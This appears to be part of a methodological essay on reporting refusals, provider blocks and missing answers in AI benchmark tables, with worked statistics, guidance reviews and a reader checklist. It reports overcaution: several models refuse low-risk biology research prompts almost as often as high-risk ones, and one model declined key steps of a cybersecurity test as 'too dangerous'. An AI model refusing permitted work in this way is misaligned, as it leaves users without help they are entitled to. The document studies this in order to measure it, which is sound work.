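The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a percentage. They account for chance variation, which the worst-case bounds leave out. If we combine the intervals and the bounds, B's full score could be from about 66 to 87 percent.

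Two sentences should accompany the table wherever it appears:

> Of the 1,000 questions, Model B gave no usable answer to 160, all about sensitive news. Its provider blocked 100 of these and the model refused the other 60, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 68.6 to 84.6 percent before allowing for chance. On the 840 questions both models answered, A scored 85.0 percent and B 81.7 percent, but only 40 of those questions were about sensitive news.

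A note can add the access route, model identifiers and dates. A second table then shows where the gaps are:

| | Sent | Refused | Blocked | Answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, routine news | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 680 |
| A, sensitive news | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| B, routine news | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 656 |
| B, sensitive news | 200 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 30 |

The intervals for the two shared-items scores overlap slightly, but overlap is a poor test of A's lead because both models answered the same questions. A paired test uses only the questions that exactly one model got right. If there were 100 such questions, the interval for A's 3.3-point lead would run from about 1.0 to 5.7 points. If there were 250, it would run from just below zero to 7.0 points, and the lead could be due to chance. The evaluator should therefore also publish the number of questions that exactly one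 model got right. *AusClinBench* reports both methods, and they agreed closely, separating 155 and 154 of its 378 pairs of models.

Refusals and unparseable replies need separate rows. *JudgeSense* warns that software that silently records refusals as parsing failures will report a formatting problem that does not exist. If the cause of a failure is unknown, the evaluator should label it as unknown. *The LALA Benchmark* comes close to this by counting blank replies for each model and acknowledging that its records do not fully explain them.

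Its counts also show why a total for the whole benchmark is not enough. In a second run, on 2,131 variants of the questions, only 2.4 percent of replies were failures. But 757 of the 860 failures came from one model, Ministral Reasoning, which lost 36 percent of its replies. Failures scored zero, so that model could not have scored above 65 percent even if all its other answers had been perfect.

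### When a higher refusal rate is not more caution

A refusal rate can mislead even when the count is right, because it does not show whether the model declined the right requests. Weidener and colleagues demonstrated this in a May 2026 paper with *RefusalBench*, a benchmark of biological research prompts (unrelated to the 2025 benchmark of the same name, which tests models on questions that can't be answered from the supplied text). They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set asked for the same kind of research task, but on subjects of low, medium and high biological risk. The researchers sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each.

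Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. The last column of the table shows Youden's J, which is the high-risk rate minus the low-risk rate, in percentage points.

| Model | All prompts | Low risk | High risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |

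Kimi refused the most but hardly distinguished between low-risk and high-risk prompts. Grok had only the seventh-highest refusal rate but distinguished between them best. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6, but about nine-tenths of the increase was on low-risk prompts. Both versions refused every high-risk prompt.

The difference measures judgment fairly only if a model should refuse the high-risk prompts, which is debatable because they were framed as legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's difference rose from 13 to 92 points, because it refused nearly all of the 15 but few of the high-risk research prompts. For a news benchmark, the equivalent is to report refusals on questions of moral blame separately from refusals on questions that the article answers.

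The paper also shows why a refusal rate needs a stated definition. Its methods section defines refusals as direct refusals and replies with no substance, but its results include direct refusals and replies that deflect. For GPT-5.4 Mini on the high-risk prompts, the rate is 31.0 percent under the first definition and 42.1 percent under the second.

Provider blocks count as refusals under both definitions. On the 15 prompts that every model should refuse, all the refusals for Claude models were filter blocks. The researchers therefore treat their Claude results as describing Anthropic's whole service, not the models alone. Separate columns for refusals and blocks would have shown this in the table.

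### Refusal rates by language

*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, reports refusals in the detail that a multilingual news benchmark needs. It counts explicit refusals by four commercial models on open-ended medical questions, with 400 replies per language. GPT-4o's overall refusal rate was only 0.44 percent, or 16 of 3,600 replies, but eight of the refusals were in Zulu (2.0 percent) and six in Swahili (1.5 percent). It refused no questions in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese or Japanese.

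Counts this small need confidence intervals. GPT-4o's refusal rate in Zulu could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.9 percent. Gemini-3-Flash refused nothing in any language, but zero refusals in 400 replies is still compatible with a rate as high as just under 1 percent. The uncertainty grows when an evaluator divides the results by both topic and language. If the 200 sensitive questions in the news example were spread evenly over five languages, a single refusal would change a language's rate by 2.5 percentage points, so counts would be more informative than percentages alone.

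*HealMed* would be even more useful if it reported refusal rates and scores for the same models. It gives refusal rates for GPT-4o and o4-mini, but they are not among the ten models it scores on the open-ended questions. Eight of those ten, all open-weight or specialized medical models, are missing from the refusal table. Readers can compare refusals with scores only for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash.

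A refusal rate also depends on who or what labeled the replies. In their test of ten languages, Vij and colleagues used disagreement between the model judge and human reviewers as one of their main measures, alongside the refusal rate. A news benchmark that uses a model judge should also report this disagreement for each language.

### What current guidance requires

Official guidance from the International Network tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version and provider, report uncertainty, and document whether safeguards were on and why. It also recommends reading transcripts for "subtle refusal behaviours". But it has no rule for scoring a refusal or block, and it does not cover how to interpret results. Its glossary defines refusals as models declining tasks because of safeguards, which does not distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a filter. An evaluator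 could follow all of this guidance and still publish B's 81.7 percent without mentioning the 160 missing answers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and endorses its proposals that evaluators release transcripts and qualify their claims. Item-level results would let readers find the missing outputs and calculate every score in the table themselves, if the files include unanswered items.

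NIST's *New Report*, which announces a separate NIST publication on statistics, AI 800-3, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. A clear case would be a table that lists two models' scores under "accuracy" when one score covers only the items the model answered and the other covers all items.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other organizations, gives more practical advice on finding refusals. It describes a cybersecurity test with unexpectedly low scores. When the researchers read the logs, they found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous", and a keyword search caught only some of these cases. They say the choice between excluding incomplete data and filling it in depends on the goals of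 the analysis.

Their worked example filters out empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. That is sensible for studying how models behave in finished runs, but in a news benchmark it could remove many of the provider blocks. The evaluator should count missing outputs before this filtering.

Conference rules are less specific. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, covers limitations, experimental settings and statistical significance, but none of its 16 questions is about missing outputs. Adding a question about how many items each model received and how many it answered would fill the most important gap.

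### Cost, clutter and unstable filters

Most of the table costs almost nothing to produce, because the counts come from logs the evaluator should already have and the scores and bounds are all calculated from the same results. Hand checks and repeated requests cost money, but repeating 40 of B's missing questions three times would take 120 calls, or 6 percent of the 2,000 in the main run. An evaluator who can't afford those calls should still publish the counts and bounds and state that nobody repeated the missing items.

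Clutter is a fairer complaint, since eleven rows for each of 30 models would be hard to read. The main table can be limited to coverage, the main score with its interval, and the worst-case bounds, and the rest can go in an appendix. *AusClinBench* fits more into its table, which lists 28 models, each with an accuracy score, an interval, a rate of confident errors, a rate of declined questions, accuracy on answered questions, and the number of questions scored. It also lists three models in a separate block because Epstein accessed them by a different route.

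Without the extra columns, readers would see only that Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 54.7 percent of all questions. It declined a fifth of them and was right on 68.8 percent of the rest. It gave confident wrong answers less often than ten models with higher accuracy. A clinic that sends declined questions to a doctor might prefer it to some of those ten, though Epstein cautions that the different access route may partly explain why it declined so many questions.

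Because filters change, a refusal rate may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. An all-items score becomes outdated for the same reason, but readers can't see why unless the blocks are reported separately. Rates can also change when only the instructions do. Weidener and colleagues tried four other wordings of the system prompt, the general instructions that come before a user's request, on 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of the three models not made by Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points across the wordings. Reports should therefore give the system prompt and dates with each refusal rate, along with the results of any repeated items, which give readers a rough idea of how long the rate will stay accurate.

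### Checking a published table

A reader with a few minutes can find most of the serious problems:

1. Compare the models named in the methods with those in the table. If one is missing, look for the reason.
2. Find how many items each model was sent and how many it answered. If the table gives only percentages, a small lead is weak evidence.
3. Work out whether each score was divided by items sent or items answered, and whether the same rule applies to every model.
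4. Calculate the worst-case bounds from the correct and missing answers. If two models' bounds overlap, their order may depend on answers nobody has seen.
5. Check the coverage for the topic and language of interest, not only the overall figure.
6. See whether refusals and provider blocks have separate counts, and how the evaluator defined a refusal.
7. Look for the access route, system prompt and dates, especially if someone plans to choose a service based on the ranking.
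8. Compare the headline claim with the rows. A claim about "all models" or about open models beating closed ones should still hold once the excluded models are taken into account.
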